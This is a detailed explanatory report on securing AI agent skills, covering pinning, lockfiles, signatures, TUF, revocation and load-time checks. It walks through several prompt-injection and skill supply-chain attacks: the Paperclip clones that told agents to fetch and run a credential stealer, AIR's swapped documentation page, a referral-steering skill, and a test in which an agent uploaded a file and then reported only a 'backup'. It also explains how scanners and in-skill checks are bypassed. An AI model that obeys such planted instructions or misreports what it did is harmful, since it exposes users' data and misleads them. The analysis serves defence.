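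The project hash has three weaknesses. The tool joins each path to the file's content with no separator, so a malicious author could hide a script's name and code at the end of `references/rates.md` and later move them into a working script without changing the hash. The tool also skips `node_modules`, a folder for JavaScript libraries, so an attacker could alter code there without changing the hash. It sorts file names by the computer's language settings instead of by their bytes, so two computers might compute different hashes for identical folders.

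Upgrading the tool can erase the contents of the user's lockfile. When the tool reads a lockfile in format version 2 or earlier, it wipes the file, and the user has to reinstall the skills to refill it. A user who relied on the file to record which folder they had reviewed would lose that record.

The Agent Skills specification doesn't define a lockfile, so tools have their own. AgentSkills CLI's *Lock files* describes a tool, separate from Vercel's, that writes the same kind of user lockfile. A small Go library documented on pkg.go.dev has separate fields for the tag, branch, commit, tree and content hash, and another field that marks whether the chosen reference can move. A tool could use that field to warn Tomas that he has pinned a movable tag.

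Astro's *docs/lockfile* describes Rosie, which writes one lockfile line per skill with its source, tag or branch, git hash, installation time and the word `pin` or `auto`. One sample line has `v15.1.0` and `auto`, so the next update may replace that version. A version number in a lockfile can therefore record what was installed without preventing updates.

Stacklok's *thv skill sync* comes closest to what Ines and Tomas need. It compares installed skills with a lockfile and reinstalls any missing or altered ones at their pinned digest. With `--check` it only reports differences, so a team can run it automatically on every change to a project. The command asks for confirmation before installing a skill because an AI agent will follow the skill's text.

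#### Pins in a plugin marketplace

Claude Code users can also get skills inside plugins from a marketplace. According to Anthropic's *Plugin marketplaces*, a marketplace is a directory, usually a git repository, with a `marketplace.json` file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. The entry for a plugin in git can include a branch or tag and an exact commit.

The marketplace's owner sets the pinned commit, however, and can change it. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, users can pin the marketplace's list itself to a branch or tag but not to a commit. Suppose Tomas's firm runs a marketplace that pins a plugin containing `travel-claims` to commit C. An attacker takes over the marketplace's repository and replaces C with a malicious commit. Claude Code would then fetch the malicious commit because the list specifies it. Tomas's settings file wouldn't reveal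 the change, since it identifies the plugin by the plugin's name and the marketplace's name.

Some plugins have no commit to pin because their marketplace entry contains a command that runs on the user's computer and produces the plugin's folder. The result may differ each time the command runs.

### The Paperclip clones

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported an attack that began with harmless copies of real skills. Paperclip is an AI tool whose developers publish its skills on GitHub under the name `paperclipai`. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, someone using the account `karli-paperclip` registered a look-alike domain and the GitHub organization `getpaperclipai` on July 2, then copied Paperclip's entire source code there.

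The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by July 5, when one already showed 2,264 installations. The skill files were still identical to the originals. On July 6 the attacker added malicious code to Paperclip's server program in the same repository but did not change the skills. The commit identifier changed, but a digest of a skill folder would not have, because the new code was outside the folder.

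On July 11 the attacker put the same file, `setup-installation.md`, in seven places. The attacker presented it as the guide for installing Paperclip and included instructions for the agent to download a program from the look-alike domain, run it and delete it. In the guide, the attacker also steered agents away from the real Paperclip package and called the attacker's copy the only supported way to install it. The main SKILL.md files still described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when Paperclip wasn't available.

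The downloaded program searched a Mac or Linux computer for 127 files likely to hold passwords, access keys or private settings, and sent the contents to the attacker. That same day the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list, with 46,600 installations across six of them. By August 2 the displayed total had passed 1.7 million. Zenity cautions that this isn't the number of victims, because the registry counts installations and one person could install several skills from the family.

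Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's warning, 22 days after the skills turned malicious. Zenity had found them only because its researchers were testing a large batch of skills for a conference talk.

The attacker had much less success on PyPI. A malicious package published there on July 13 lasted less than two hours before someone reported it, and another on July 20 lasted less than one. Both packages sent stolen data to the look-alike domain in the skills' installation guide. A July 13 search of skills.sh for that domain could have exposed the skills almost three weeks earlier.

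### Three users and two timelines

Suppose three people install one of these skills on July 5, while it is still clean. Tomas takes the latest version every day. Ines has pinned the folder's digest. Jonas uses an installer that accepts a new version only after three days.

| Date | Tomas: latest version | Ines: pinned digest | Jonas: three-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 5 | Clean | Clean | Clean |
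| July 11: the attacker adds the guide | Malicious after his next update | Clean | Clean |
| July 14: the three days end | Malicious | Clean | Malicious |
| August 2: the platforms remove the skills | Malicious copy still on his disk | Clean copy still on her disk | Malicious copy still on his disk |

The wait protected Jonas for three days, but the attack lasted 22. The same wait would have kept both PyPI packages off his computer, along with the malicious versions of TanStack and Axios, which people noticed within hours. A waiting period works only if somebody examines the release in the meantime. It still works when every user waits if automated scanners and paid researchers check releases, but if a registry relies on victims to report problems, making everyone wait would only delay the first report.

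Ines was safe because of her timing. If she had first installed the skill on July 12, when it was trending, she would have pinned the malicious version. Her July 5 copy also came from an impostor, but its digest would have matched one taken from the real `paperclipai` repository, so she might never have noticed.

A waiting period also has to start when Jonas's installer, or a registry he trusts, first recorded the new files, because an attacker can give a git commit any date. The installer must then install those same files. If it waits three days and fetches whatever is on the branch by then, it may install something only an hour old.

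Pinning works worst when the pinned version is itself bad. Suppose `travel-claims` 1.2 has an accidental bug in `total.py`. The script passes the names of receipt files to the command line without checking them, so a specially written file name can run a command on the user's computer. Mara learns of this and publishes a corrected version, 1.3, on September 1.

| Date | Tomas: latest version | Ines: pinned digest | Jonas: three-day wait |
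| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 31 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| September 1: Mara publishes the fix | Safe after his next update | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| September 4: the three days end | Safe | Vulnerable | Safe |
| December 1 | Safe | Vulnerable, unless she has changed the pin | Safe |

Jonas's three-day wait is more dangerous when a release fixes a security flaw, because anyone can compare 1.3 with 1.2 and learn how to attack people who haven't updated. He could let security fixes skip the wait, but he should require confirmation from someone other than the publisher, such as the registry or his firm's security team. Otherwise, an attacker would label a malicious release a security fix.

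Ines has to check for security notices about her pinned version, because `gh skill update` skips pinned skills and may not warn her about a problem. A firm could reasonably pin digests, have a program propose each new version a few days after its release, and have someone read the changes before moving the pin. Most changes to a text skill are short enough to read in minutes.

### Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks

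Someone who controls only a mirror (a server that redistributes copies) can do harm by serving genuine old releases, because Mara's signature on them is still valid. The attackers described so far all needed to publish something new.

In a rollback attack, the mirror offers version 1.2 again after Tomas has installed 1.3, which brings back the flaw in `total.py`. In a freeze attack, it keeps presenting 1.2 as the latest version, so Tomas never learns that 1.3 exists. In a mix-and-match attack, it combines genuine files that were never current at the same time. For example, if Mara's newest `travel-claims` relied on Ines's skill `firm-allowances`, the mirror could send the newest version of one with last year's version of the other.

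A digest in an index doesn't prevent any of this. Entries in Cloudflare's format have no version number, expiry date or signature, so a year-old index passes every digest check if the mirror also supplies the year-old files.

The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is an open specification for preventing these attacks. Sigstore uses it to distribute its own trust root. A registry that used TUF would publish several small signed files, each with a version number and an expiry date. In simplified form, they might look like this:

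```
root        version 3    which keys may sign each file,
                         and how many must sign         expires in a year
timestamp   version 907  current snapshot is 212        expires tomorrow
snapshot    version 212  Mara's list is 14, Ines's 6    expires in a week
Mara's list version 14   travel-claims 1.3:
                         length and SHA-256 digest      expires in a year
```

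TUF calls the lists of files "targets". Tomas's updater starts with a root file that it already trusts and does the following:

1. It looks for newer root files and accepts them one at a time. Enough keys from both the old root and the new one must have signed each.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature and expiry date. It refuses a version number lower than the last one it saw.
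3. It downloads snapshot 212, makes the same checks, and also refuses if any list in it has a lower number than before.
4. It downloads version 14 of Mara's list, exactly as the snapshot specifies, and checks its signature and expiry date.
5. It downloads the skill and compares its length and digest with the list.

The version numbers prevent rollback. If Tomas's updater has already received version 14 of Mara's list, it rejects version 13, even though her signature on version 13 is genuine. A new user's updater has no record of earlier versions, so the expiry dates have to protect that user from old files.

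Expiring timestamps also limit a freeze attack. The mirror can keep serving today's files, but the timestamp expires tomorrow, and Tomas's updater will then report an error instead of showing that he is up to date. The attacker can therefore hide a new release for about a day. The updater checks the expiry time against the computer's clock, so malware that sets the clock back can extend the freeze.

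The snapshot prevents mix-and-match attacks by fixing which versions of the lists belong together. If snapshot 212 pairs version 14 of Mara's list with version 6 of Ines's, the updater won't accept version 14 of Mara's with version 5 of Ines's. If one publisher signs both skills in a single list, that list already fixes which versions of the skills belong together.

TUF also limits the damage from a stolen key. The registry has to sign a new timestamp every day, so the timestamp key usually stays on a server connected to the internet. A thief who copies it can keep users on old releases but can't add a malicious skill, because that requires the key for one of the lists. Publishers can keep those keys offline, and the registry can require several people to sign a new root.

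TUF makes the registry somewhat less reliable. If the daily signing job fails over a weekend, every user sees an error on Monday even though there was no attack. TUF makes more sense for registries than for a single author with three skills, who is unlikely to run such a service. It also can't correct the publisher's own choices, so if Mara's list includes a malicious release, TUF will still deliver it promptly and intact.

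### Withdrawing a key, a release or an account

Suppose Mara discovers in May that someone copied her long-lived signing key in March. She publicly revokes the key, and users remove it from their lists. Their software then also rejects the good release she signed in January. To keep accepting that release, users need independent evidence that the signature existed before March, such as a timestamp from a transparency log. A timestamp can't distinguish her releases from the thief's between March and May, because both were signing then. Mara has to work out which of those releases she made and sign them again with a new key.

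With Sigstore, Mara has no long-lived key to revoke, so she has to identify the bad signatures in her notice, by digest or by the period when the thief had access to her login. With TUF, the registry publishes a new root without the stolen key, and updaters check for a new root before anything else.

Revoking a release doesn't require revoking a key. If Mara signed 1.2 herself and later found the flaw, she can keep her key and withdraw only that release. She can delete it from GitHub, but this mainly stops new installations. People who pinned the tag will get an unexplained error if they reinstall, and people who already have 1.2 won't be notified. A useful withdrawal notice gives the digest, the reason and a safe replacement. Python's and Rust's package registries also have a milder measure, yanking, which keeps a version available to people who have pinned it exactly but stops installers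 from choosing it for anyone else. Yanking is enough for a release with an outdated allowance in `rates.md`, but a release with a malicious script should be removed completely.

Closing an account is the broadest measure. It was right for `karli-paperclip`, an account that existed to impersonate others. If a registry closed Mara's account after a thief used her password, it would also remove every good skill she had published and perhaps break the work of people who depend on them. Registries therefore need separate ways to block one release, one skill and one account.

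A withdrawal notice is vulnerable to the same freeze attack as an update, because an attacker who can stop it from reaching Tomas can keep him on the bad release. His software should therefore fetch a signed list of withdrawn digests with an expiry date, like TUF's timestamp. If it can't get a fresh list, it must either stop using the skill or continue with a warning, and each firm must choose which.

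#### Names that someone else can take

Removing a skill can create a risk if its name becomes available again. Suppose a registry reserves deleted names for 90 days. Mara removes `travel-claims` in January, and in April a stranger registers the name and uploads his own version 1.2. Anyone whose lockfile lists only that name and version will install his files. He can plan the date because he knows when the reservation ends. If the lockfile also had a digest of Mara's files and the installer checked it, the installation would fail.

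Registries can prevent this by never giving a deleted name to a different owner. GitHub similarly protects the tags of immutable releases. If Mara deletes her repository and someone creates another with the same name, nobody can reuse those tags there. Her ordinary tags and branches aren't protected, so a pin to `v1` could lead to the new owner's files.

#### Copies that remain

Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove it from anyone's computer. Zenity warns that the Paperclip instructions may survive in other repositories, on sites that collect skills and on users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* says people who installed the skills have to delete them by hand.

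Finding every copy of a skill can be difficult. If `gh skill` installed the copy, the tracking fields in SKILL.md include the source repository, so Tomas can search his projects for the repository's name. Vercel's tool keeps the source in its lockfiles, which aren't included when someone copies a skill folder by hand. He also has to check cached copies, such as the ones Claude Code keeps of installed plugins.

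Zenity Labs published SHA-256 digests of the malicious files so that defenders could search for exact matches. Software that blocks these digests still accepts every other file, so the check is much easier to evade than a pin, which accepts only one digest. The list already has three versions of `setup-installation.md` from a single month, and changing one space would create a fourth with an unlisted digest. Searching for the attacker's domain would also find edited copies, until the attacker registered another domain.

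Deleting the skill doesn't undo what it did. If the downloaded program ran, Zenity advises treating the whole computer as compromised. Users who can't rule out that it ran should replace every password and access key it could have read. Lockfiles and installation times help identify who needs to do this. If a project's lockfile has a July 5 digest that still matches its folder, the project probably never held the malicious guide. Investigators can't make this comparison if the lockfile records only the skill's name.

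## Instructions and code that a skill fetches after installation

A skill's behavior can change even though its folder still matches the pinned digest. Suppose step 2 of `travel-claims` has the agent look up the daily allowance on a web page instead of in `references/rates.md`. Mara's signature covers the page's address, which is part of SKILL.md, but not the page's contents. Whoever controls the page can rewrite it without changing any files on Tomas's disk.

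### Where a signed package ends

The signature covers only the files in the folder, but the agent's behavior also depends on what the skill has it fetch, such as web pages, data files, software packages or other skills. Even if Tomas verifies the folder, confirms that Mara signed it, compares it with her repository and refuses every update, his agent may still follow a page that someone rewrote this morning. Pinning the skill protects him only from changes that arrive as new releases.

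Many skills depend on outside material. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a program to search the headers, prose and scripts of 1.43 million skills for dependencies. They found that 22.25% of skills depend on external services, 15.48% on software packages and 8.92% on other skills. These figures are estimates, because skills have no standard place to declare dependencies and the program has to infer many of them from prose. On a hand-labelled test set, the program scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and false dependencies.

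*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the security firm AIR of 142,836 published skills. About one in eight, 17,822, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counts 67 skills whose code downloads and runs a script when the skill is used. A scanner that reads only the files in the skill's folder can't examine such a script, because it hasn't been downloaded yet.

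Ordinary software libraries also fetch data, but they normally don't treat it as instructions. If a Python library downloads a table of exchange rates, its code already determines what happens to each column, and an attacker who controls the table needs a bug in that code to do anything else. An agent has no fixed program that determines what it does after reading a page. The model reads the page in the same context as SKILL.md, so a sentence on the page telling it to send the receipts somewhere could work just like a malicious fifth step. Li and colleagues attribute this to the format, which has no boundary between data and instructions. They also note that models respond differently to the same attack, so the sentence won't always work.

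Fetched text can also trigger a bug in a legitimate script. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, points out that an agent builds a script's inputs from the user's request and outside content. Suppose Tomas still has version 1.2 of `travel-claims`, in which a specially written file name can run a command. A web page could trigger the bug by suggesting such a name for the receipts. The study also found that the number of flaws in a skill's files is a poor guide to how many an agent reaches when it runs the skill.

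### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026 AIR reported an experiment in which it left a skill unchanged and replaced a page that the skill linked to. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill, `brand-landingpage`, offered to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub marketplace repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, bookmarks that many people treat as a sign of quality. It was accepted after a few days, so the skill appeared to have those stars. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

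The folder contained no setup commands, so the agent had to get them from a documentation page on a domain that included Stitch's name but belonged to AIR. At first the link led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those built into skills.sh. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that instructed agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

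A careful human reader might also have missed the problem. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill file, which was still public on September 23, and found no malicious line. Its instructions were for the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest author would write much the same for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong, and Ines would have caught it only by checking where Google hosts Stitch.

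AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them by the email addresses it received. The Hacker News cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the number, the corporate accounts or AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR was also about to launch its own skill marketplace. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the figure with a link to The Hacker News, so it isn't independent confirmation.

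The evidence for the method is better. Hoppe found the pull request, its review and the skill file on GitHub, and The Hacker News reports that others had independently demonstrated the same weakness in scanners. The result for signatures doesn't depend on how many agents AIR reached. If AIR had signed the folder, the signature would have been valid before and after the replacement, and a digest recorded by Ines would still have matched.

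### A product list that the publisher could edit

A remote file can also steer an agent without containing any commands. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one such skill, `money-radar`, from its study of ClawHub between February and May 2026. The skill's stated purpose was to advise users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on brokers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from a server. Each product had a referral link, and SKILL.md contained an instruction to always use those links.

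The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list. Someone who asked the same question in April and in May could have received different advice because another broker had started paying a higher commission, even though the skill's digest was the same. Unit 42 documents that the publisher had this control and used the skill for financial gain, but doesn't report how many people followed the links or how much they lost. After Unit 42 reported the skill, ClawHub's operators deleted it and banned the account.

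Unit 42 recommends monitoring a skill's outgoing connections and comparing them with its documentation. This would expose a connection to an undisclosed server, but `money-radar` documented its download in SKILL.md and would have passed. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to question why the person who earned the commissions also supplied the list.

### Extending the signature's coverage

A hypothetical version 2.0 of `travel-claims` depends on three things outside its folder. It reads today's exchange rate from a central bank's web page, takes the daily allowances from a finance ministry's PDF, and fills in `claim.xlsx` with openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets.

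The simplest way to cover the PDF with Mara's signature is to copy it into `references/`, where Ines can also read it during her review. Mara needs permission to redistribute it, and she has to publish a new release whenever the ministry changes an allowance, which is manageable for a table that changes once a year.

If Mara can't redistribute the PDF, she can pin it by putting its address and SHA-256 digest in the signed folder. A script in the skill downloads the file, computes its digest and stops if the two don't match. Because the signature covers the expected digest, nobody with access to the ministry's server can replace the file unnoticed. When the ministry publishes a correction, the check fails until Mara has read the new version and released a new digest.

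The script has to do the comparison itself. If SKILL.md only contains an instruction to check the digest, the model may skip the step or report a match without computing the digest. The agent also has to read the copy that the script checked, because a second download could return a different file. Ordinary web pages are hard to pin this way, since many include a date or an advertisement that changes the bytes between visits. The PDF's digest covers the addresses of any links inside it, but not the pages they lead to.

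#### Python packages and other skills

Python scripts can list the packages they need in a comment at the top (PEP 723), and the tool `uv` installs those packages when the script runs. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep in which `uv run` installed unpinned packages without notifying the user. If Mara's comment lists `openpyxl` without a version, Tomas gets whichever version is current on the day he files his claim. An attacker who publishes a malicious version on Thursday can reach him even though Ines read every file on Monday.

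Writing `openpyxl==3.1.5` fixes the version of that package but not of the packages it depends on, which are its transitive dependencies. openpyxl needs another package, et_xmlfile, so Mara's locked list has to include both:

```
openpyxl==3.1.5     --hash=sha256:(digest of the package file)
et_xmlfile==2.0.0   --hash=sha256:(digest of the package file)
```

With `--require-hashes`, Python's package installer, pip, rejects any package that isn't on the list or doesn't match its listed digest. Mara should also set pip to accept only prebuilt packages, because building one from source can download tools that the list doesn't cover.

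Making the list can also catch an invented package name. Li and colleagues describe skills that refer to packages a language model made up, and attackers who then register those names. Mara has to download each package to record its digest, so she would notice if one didn't exist, unless an attacker had already registered its name.

A skill that relies on another skill also brings in that skill's dependencies. If version 2.0 also used Ines's `firm-allowances`, the name alone wouldn't identify that skill, since Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other. Mara would have to record the repository, path, commit and a digest of the folder, and do the same for everything `firm-allowances` needs.

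People often miss these indirect dependencies. In the dependency graphs that Jia and colleagues built, more than 70% of the npm and PyPI packages came from reused skills rather than the skill's own declarations. Of the dependencies on Axios, the JavaScript library that attackers compromised in March 2026, 98.01% were only indirect. In those cases, a reviewer who read only the top-level skill would not have seen that it could install Axios.

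Jia and colleagues recommend a manifest with separate entries for skills, packages and services, each with its source and version. They also recommend that authors keep records similar to lockfiles. If Mara put such a manifest in her signed folder, with a digest for each fixed item, her signature would indirectly cover those items. But the Agent Skills specification doesn't define such a manifest, so only installers written for her format would check it.

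#### Declared hosts

Mara can't record a digest for the exchange-rate page, because the page is supposed to change every day. She can at least declare the hosts (named servers) that the skill has to contact: the central bank's, the ministry's and, during installation, the Python package index's. The agent software or a separate network filter then blocks every other connection while the skill runs. If someone adds an instruction to the bank's page to download a program from an undeclared server, the download fails.

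The filter has to be outside the skill's control. The specification's `allowed-tools` field lists tools, not hosts, and Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies it but Anthropic's Agent SDK doesn't read it. Claude Code can also isolate a skill from the network, but the specification doesn't require any agent to do so.

Even a strict filter has gaps. If Mara allowed GitHub's file server, the agent could download files from any GitHub user. The agent could also send data to an allowed host, for example by requesting a page whose address contains Tomas's bank details. Some agents fetch web pages from their vendor's servers, so those requests don't pass through a filter on Tomas's computer. In the `money-radar` case, the publisher could have declared his own server.

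With these measures in place, version 2.0 would have this coverage:

| Outside item | What Mara adds to the signed folder | What stays uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange-rate page | Its address and the allowed host | Everything on the page |
| Allowance table | Its address and digest, or a copy | Whether the ministry has since replaced it |
| openpyxl and et_xmlfile | Exact versions and digests | Flaws or malicious code already in those versions |

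The folder also doesn't include the Python interpreter, the model or Tomas's receipts. A restaurant could print an instruction to the agent on a receipt.

### Skills that need live data

One objection is that many useful skills would stop working if authors had to fix all their content in advance. A skill that used last month's exchange rate would give the wrong total, and an agent relying on a copied manual for a fast-changing program may use commands that no longer exist.

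The skill needs only the current exchange rate from the page, so Mara can write a script that fetches the page, finds the rate, checks that it has today's date and is within 5% of yesterday's, and prints only the number. If someone adds an instruction to the page, the model never receives it.

Li and colleagues compare a skill's text with SQL, the database query language, where a program can send the query and the values separately so that the database never treats a value as part of the query. A skill's text has no such separation, but Mara's script creates one for this single number. The separation is easy to break by accident, because many scripts print whatever they received when something goes wrong. An attacker could damage the page on purpose so that his text appears in the error message. The agent might also open the page itself after the script fails, so its web tool should have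 no access to that address.

Separating data from instructions doesn't work for documentation that the agent is supposed to act on. AIR's page posed as installation documentation, which consists of instructions. An agent that treats them as data can't install anything, but if it follows them, the page's owner controls what it installs. Like SKILL.md, such a page needs a fixed version, a reviewer and a new release when it changes. The skill may then be a few days behind the program it describes.

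Some registry audits already distinguish between web pages an agent reads for information and pages that supply its instructions. An audit on skills.sh covers a skill that reads the current README file of an Anthropic code repository. It notes that the agent may encounter untrusted text on ordinary web pages, and it gives a separate medium-level warning about the README because its content directly controls the agent's instructions. The README's address points to the repository's main branch, so its text can change with any update. An address with a full commit identifier would keep the text from changing.

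A loader can't enforce the distinction for free text, because it supplies the text of SKILL.md, while later downloads usually go through the agent's other tools. The agent software can put markers around fetched text and instruct the model to ignore any commands inside them, but the model reads everything in one context and may follow the commands anyway. Registries don't always require these precautions. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *exploiting-broken-link-hijacking* (2026), an audit of a skill that collects links from outside websites, records that the skill neither marks nor filters what it fetches. The skill still received a "Pass" and the risk level "SAFE".

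The agent software can, however, limit what the agent does after reading outside text. For example, it could block the email tool until Tomas approves the message. This works even if the model has accepted a malicious instruction, because the program that runs the tools makes the check. The approval request has to show him the recipient and the attachments, or he is likely to approve it without checking.

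None of these controls can show that live data is trustworthy. The product list in `money-radar` was ordinary data in a regular format, so a script that checked only the format would have accepted it. Mara's script would also accept an exchange rate that was wrong by 2%. She could have it compare the rate with a second bank's and stop if the two differ by more than a small amount. Financial recommendations are harder to check this way, because two honest advisers may choose different brokers. The agent should at least tell the user where the list came from and who earns a commission from it.

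## Where the check runs: installer, loader or model

Tomas's agent can follow an altered copy of `travel-claims` even if Mara signed the skill and his installer verified the signature, because the folder can change after the check. Checking a digest or signature covers only the folder's contents at that moment. A program can run the check when Mara publishes the skill, when Tomas installs it or each time his agent loads it. Some authors also ask the model to do the check.

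### What can change after each check

| Who checks, and when | What the check can catch | What can still change afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registry, at publication | An upload that doesn't match its signature | The registry's copy, or the repository it points to |
| Installer, at installation | Changes at the registry or in transit | The files on Tomas's disk, and whether anyone has withdrawn the release |
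| Loader, at each load | Edits on disk and, with fresh data, withdrawn releases | Files that the agent opens later in the session |
| Model, after reading the skill | At most a careless edit | The model's own behavior, since it has already read the text |

A check at publication helps every user at once, but it applies only to the files the registry received. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the registry stores only an address, the publisher can replace the files after the review.

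A check at installation closes that gap but misses any skill that no installer handled. If Tomas copies a colleague's project with git, its skills arrive with it, and his loader may find them the next time the agent starts. Skills that come directly from an MCP server don't pass through an installer either. Every skill has to pass through the loader before the model reads it as a skill, so the loader is the best place for the final check. The earlier checks are still useful because they stop a bad package before it reaches anyone's disk.

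### A skill that changes on disk

Suppose Tomas's installer verifies `travel-claims` on Monday. On Wednesday, malware on his laptop adds a sentence to step 4 instructing the agent to upload the receipts. On Thursday, the loader reads the folder and gives the model the altered text. Mara's signature would now fail verification, but the installer checked it only on Monday and no program checks it again.

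The agent can also edit the skill, because SKILL.md is an ordinary file and many agents have permission to write files. If Tomas mentions that the allowance for Lisbon has gone up, the agent might correct `references/rates.md`. A week later, an instruction printed on a restaurant receipt might get the agent to add a line to SKILL.md. The instruction would then return every time the skill loads, whereas an instruction on a receipt normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it.

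A load-time check detects all three edits, but it can't distinguish the honest correction from the two attacks. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes a rule for edits by the agent. A loaded skill stays fixed for the whole session, and any attempt to change it counts as an irreversible action, like sending an email. A person must approve the edit, and a log records the folder's digests from before and after, even if the person refuses. An approved edit creates a new skill, which needs its own verification before the next session.

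This would be a lot of work for one allowance. Tomas could instead keep his corrections in a file outside the signed folder, where they don't invalidate Mara's signature and he can easily see what he has added.

Malware won't ask for approval, so the loader has to rely on the comparison, and whatever it compares with must be stored safely. If the expected digest is in a lockfile in Tomas's home directory, a program running under his account can change both the skill and the lockfile. A signature is harder to forge because the malware doesn't have Mara's private key, but it may be able to add its own key to Tomas's list of trusted signers or replace the loader. Shen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker can't tamper with the loader, which runs at the AI provider. On a laptop, a firm can partly protect against it by making the agent program and the list of keys writable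 only from an administrator's account.

The files can also change between the check and their use. If another program edits `total.py` after the loader verifies the folder but before the agent runs the script, the agent runs unchecked code. To prevent this, the loader can copy the folder to a place where neither the agent nor Tomas's other programs can write, verify the copy, and have the agent read and run everything from there.

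### Checking at every load

Shen and colleagues built a research prototype, SIGIL, in which every skill has to pass through one loader that the model can't bypass. When the user or the agent asks for a skill, the loader looks up the record of the approved version and checks the content against it. It then compares the permissions the skill declares with those the user has granted. The loader gives the skill's text to the model only after both checks.

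To test this, the researchers altered each of 50 clean skills in five ways, and the loader blocked all 250 copies. Any working hash comparison should block them, so the result mainly confirms that the loader runs the comparison. The test doesn't cover attacks on the loader itself.

Loading a skill took between 51.7 and 157.6 milliseconds on average, depending on which database or blockchain held the records, and fetching the record took nearly all of that time. The local part of the check took less than half a millisecond for a skill of about 13 kilobytes. A loader with its own copy of the records could therefore check a small skill every time without a noticeable delay, although it would still have to fetch revocation data regularly.

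Metere has the loader do its work at startup, before the agent reads anything from outside. Each skill needs a signed manifest, which here lists the actions the skill may take as well as identifying its signer. The loader then goes through seven steps:

1. It reads the manifest and rejects missing or unknown fields.
2. It looks for the signer in the list of trusted keys.
3. It verifies the signature over the manifest and the skill's content.
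4. It checks that this signer may sign skills of this security class.
5. It checks that this user may load them.
6. It checks that the signer may vouch for the amount of testing the manifest claims.
7. It passes the list of permitted actions to the program that controls the agent's tools.

A failure at any step stops the skill from loading, and no further skills can load until the agent restarts.

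The loader should check every skill at startup, because that is when the model receives each skill's name and description. If the loader checks `travel-claims` only when the agent activates it, the model has already received an unchecked description.

### Why a skill cannot vouch for itself

A check written into the skill doesn't stop an attacker who can edit the skill. Suppose Mara has no loader to rely on, so she adds a first step that tells the agent to compute the folder's digest, compare it with the one in a separate file, and stop if they differ. An attacker who can edit step 4 can also delete this step. Keeping the step and replacing the stored digest works better for him, because the agent will then tell Tomas that the skill is intact.

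The instruction to check for a malicious sentence also comes too late, because the model receives the whole body of SKILL.md at once, including that sentence.

*The Skill Ceiling* (Phan, 2026) describes an attempt to build such a check into a real skill that assesses a user's English. The package lists SHA-256 hashes for its files. SKILL.md also includes a routine-looking step in which the model reads the licence to confirm the terms of use. The licence contains the hash of SKILL.md, with instructions to recompute it and warn the user if it differs. Someone who copies and alters the skill might not think to look for a security check in the licence.

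This works only while the attacker doesn't know about it. It also depends on the model following an instruction in a licence file, and developers are training models to distrust instructions in unexpected places. Phan suspects the trap would work best on the models that follow instructions most readily, which would also follow an added line telling them to skip the licence. Phan didn't test the design against attackers. Another idea, having the skill contact a server to confirm that it is genuine, didn't get past the design stage because the skill being checked would supply the server's address.

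The list of hashes is still useful if a separate program checks it against a copy from a trusted source. The skill then supplies data for the check but doesn't control whether the check runs.

### Phan's argument for an outside signal

Phan draws a general conclusion from this about prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions where a model will read them and act on them. The argument has five premises:

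1. A skill is text that a model reads and follows. An example is an instruction in a baking skill to ask which flour the user has.
2. A prompt injection is also text that a model reads and follows, such as a line in a report that tells the model to leave the conflicts of interest out of its summary.
3. Models have no reliable internal means of separating instructions from information, because their training rewards them for acting on what they read.
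4. Nothing in the file can settle which of the two it is, since an attacker can copy any claim of authority that an honest author can write.
5. A defence that suppresses all instructions in files therefore also disables skills, and one that lets them all through lets injections through too.

It follows that something outside the text has to establish which instructions have permission to be there.

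Phan self-published the paper, wrote it with one AI model, used two others as reviewers, and took most of the figures on skill attacks from other people's work. Its publication therefore gives the argument little authority, and each premise needs support from other sources.

The first two premises have good support. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) describes a test using the PowerPoint skill that Anthropic publishes. The researchers added a line telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it requested permission to run Python commands, and they chose the option not to be asked again. Claude Code then usually ran the script without another request and reported that it had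 made a backup.

The added line looks like any other step in a skill. Schmotz and colleagues conclude that a defence which looks for instructions hidden in data can't work here, because a skill consists of instructions. They also found that the attack worked equally well from the description, which is another reason to check a skill before listing it. Their short preprint shows that the attack is possible, but it covers one altered skill and reports no success rates. The attack also needs a user who doesn't read the files and grants a broad permission.

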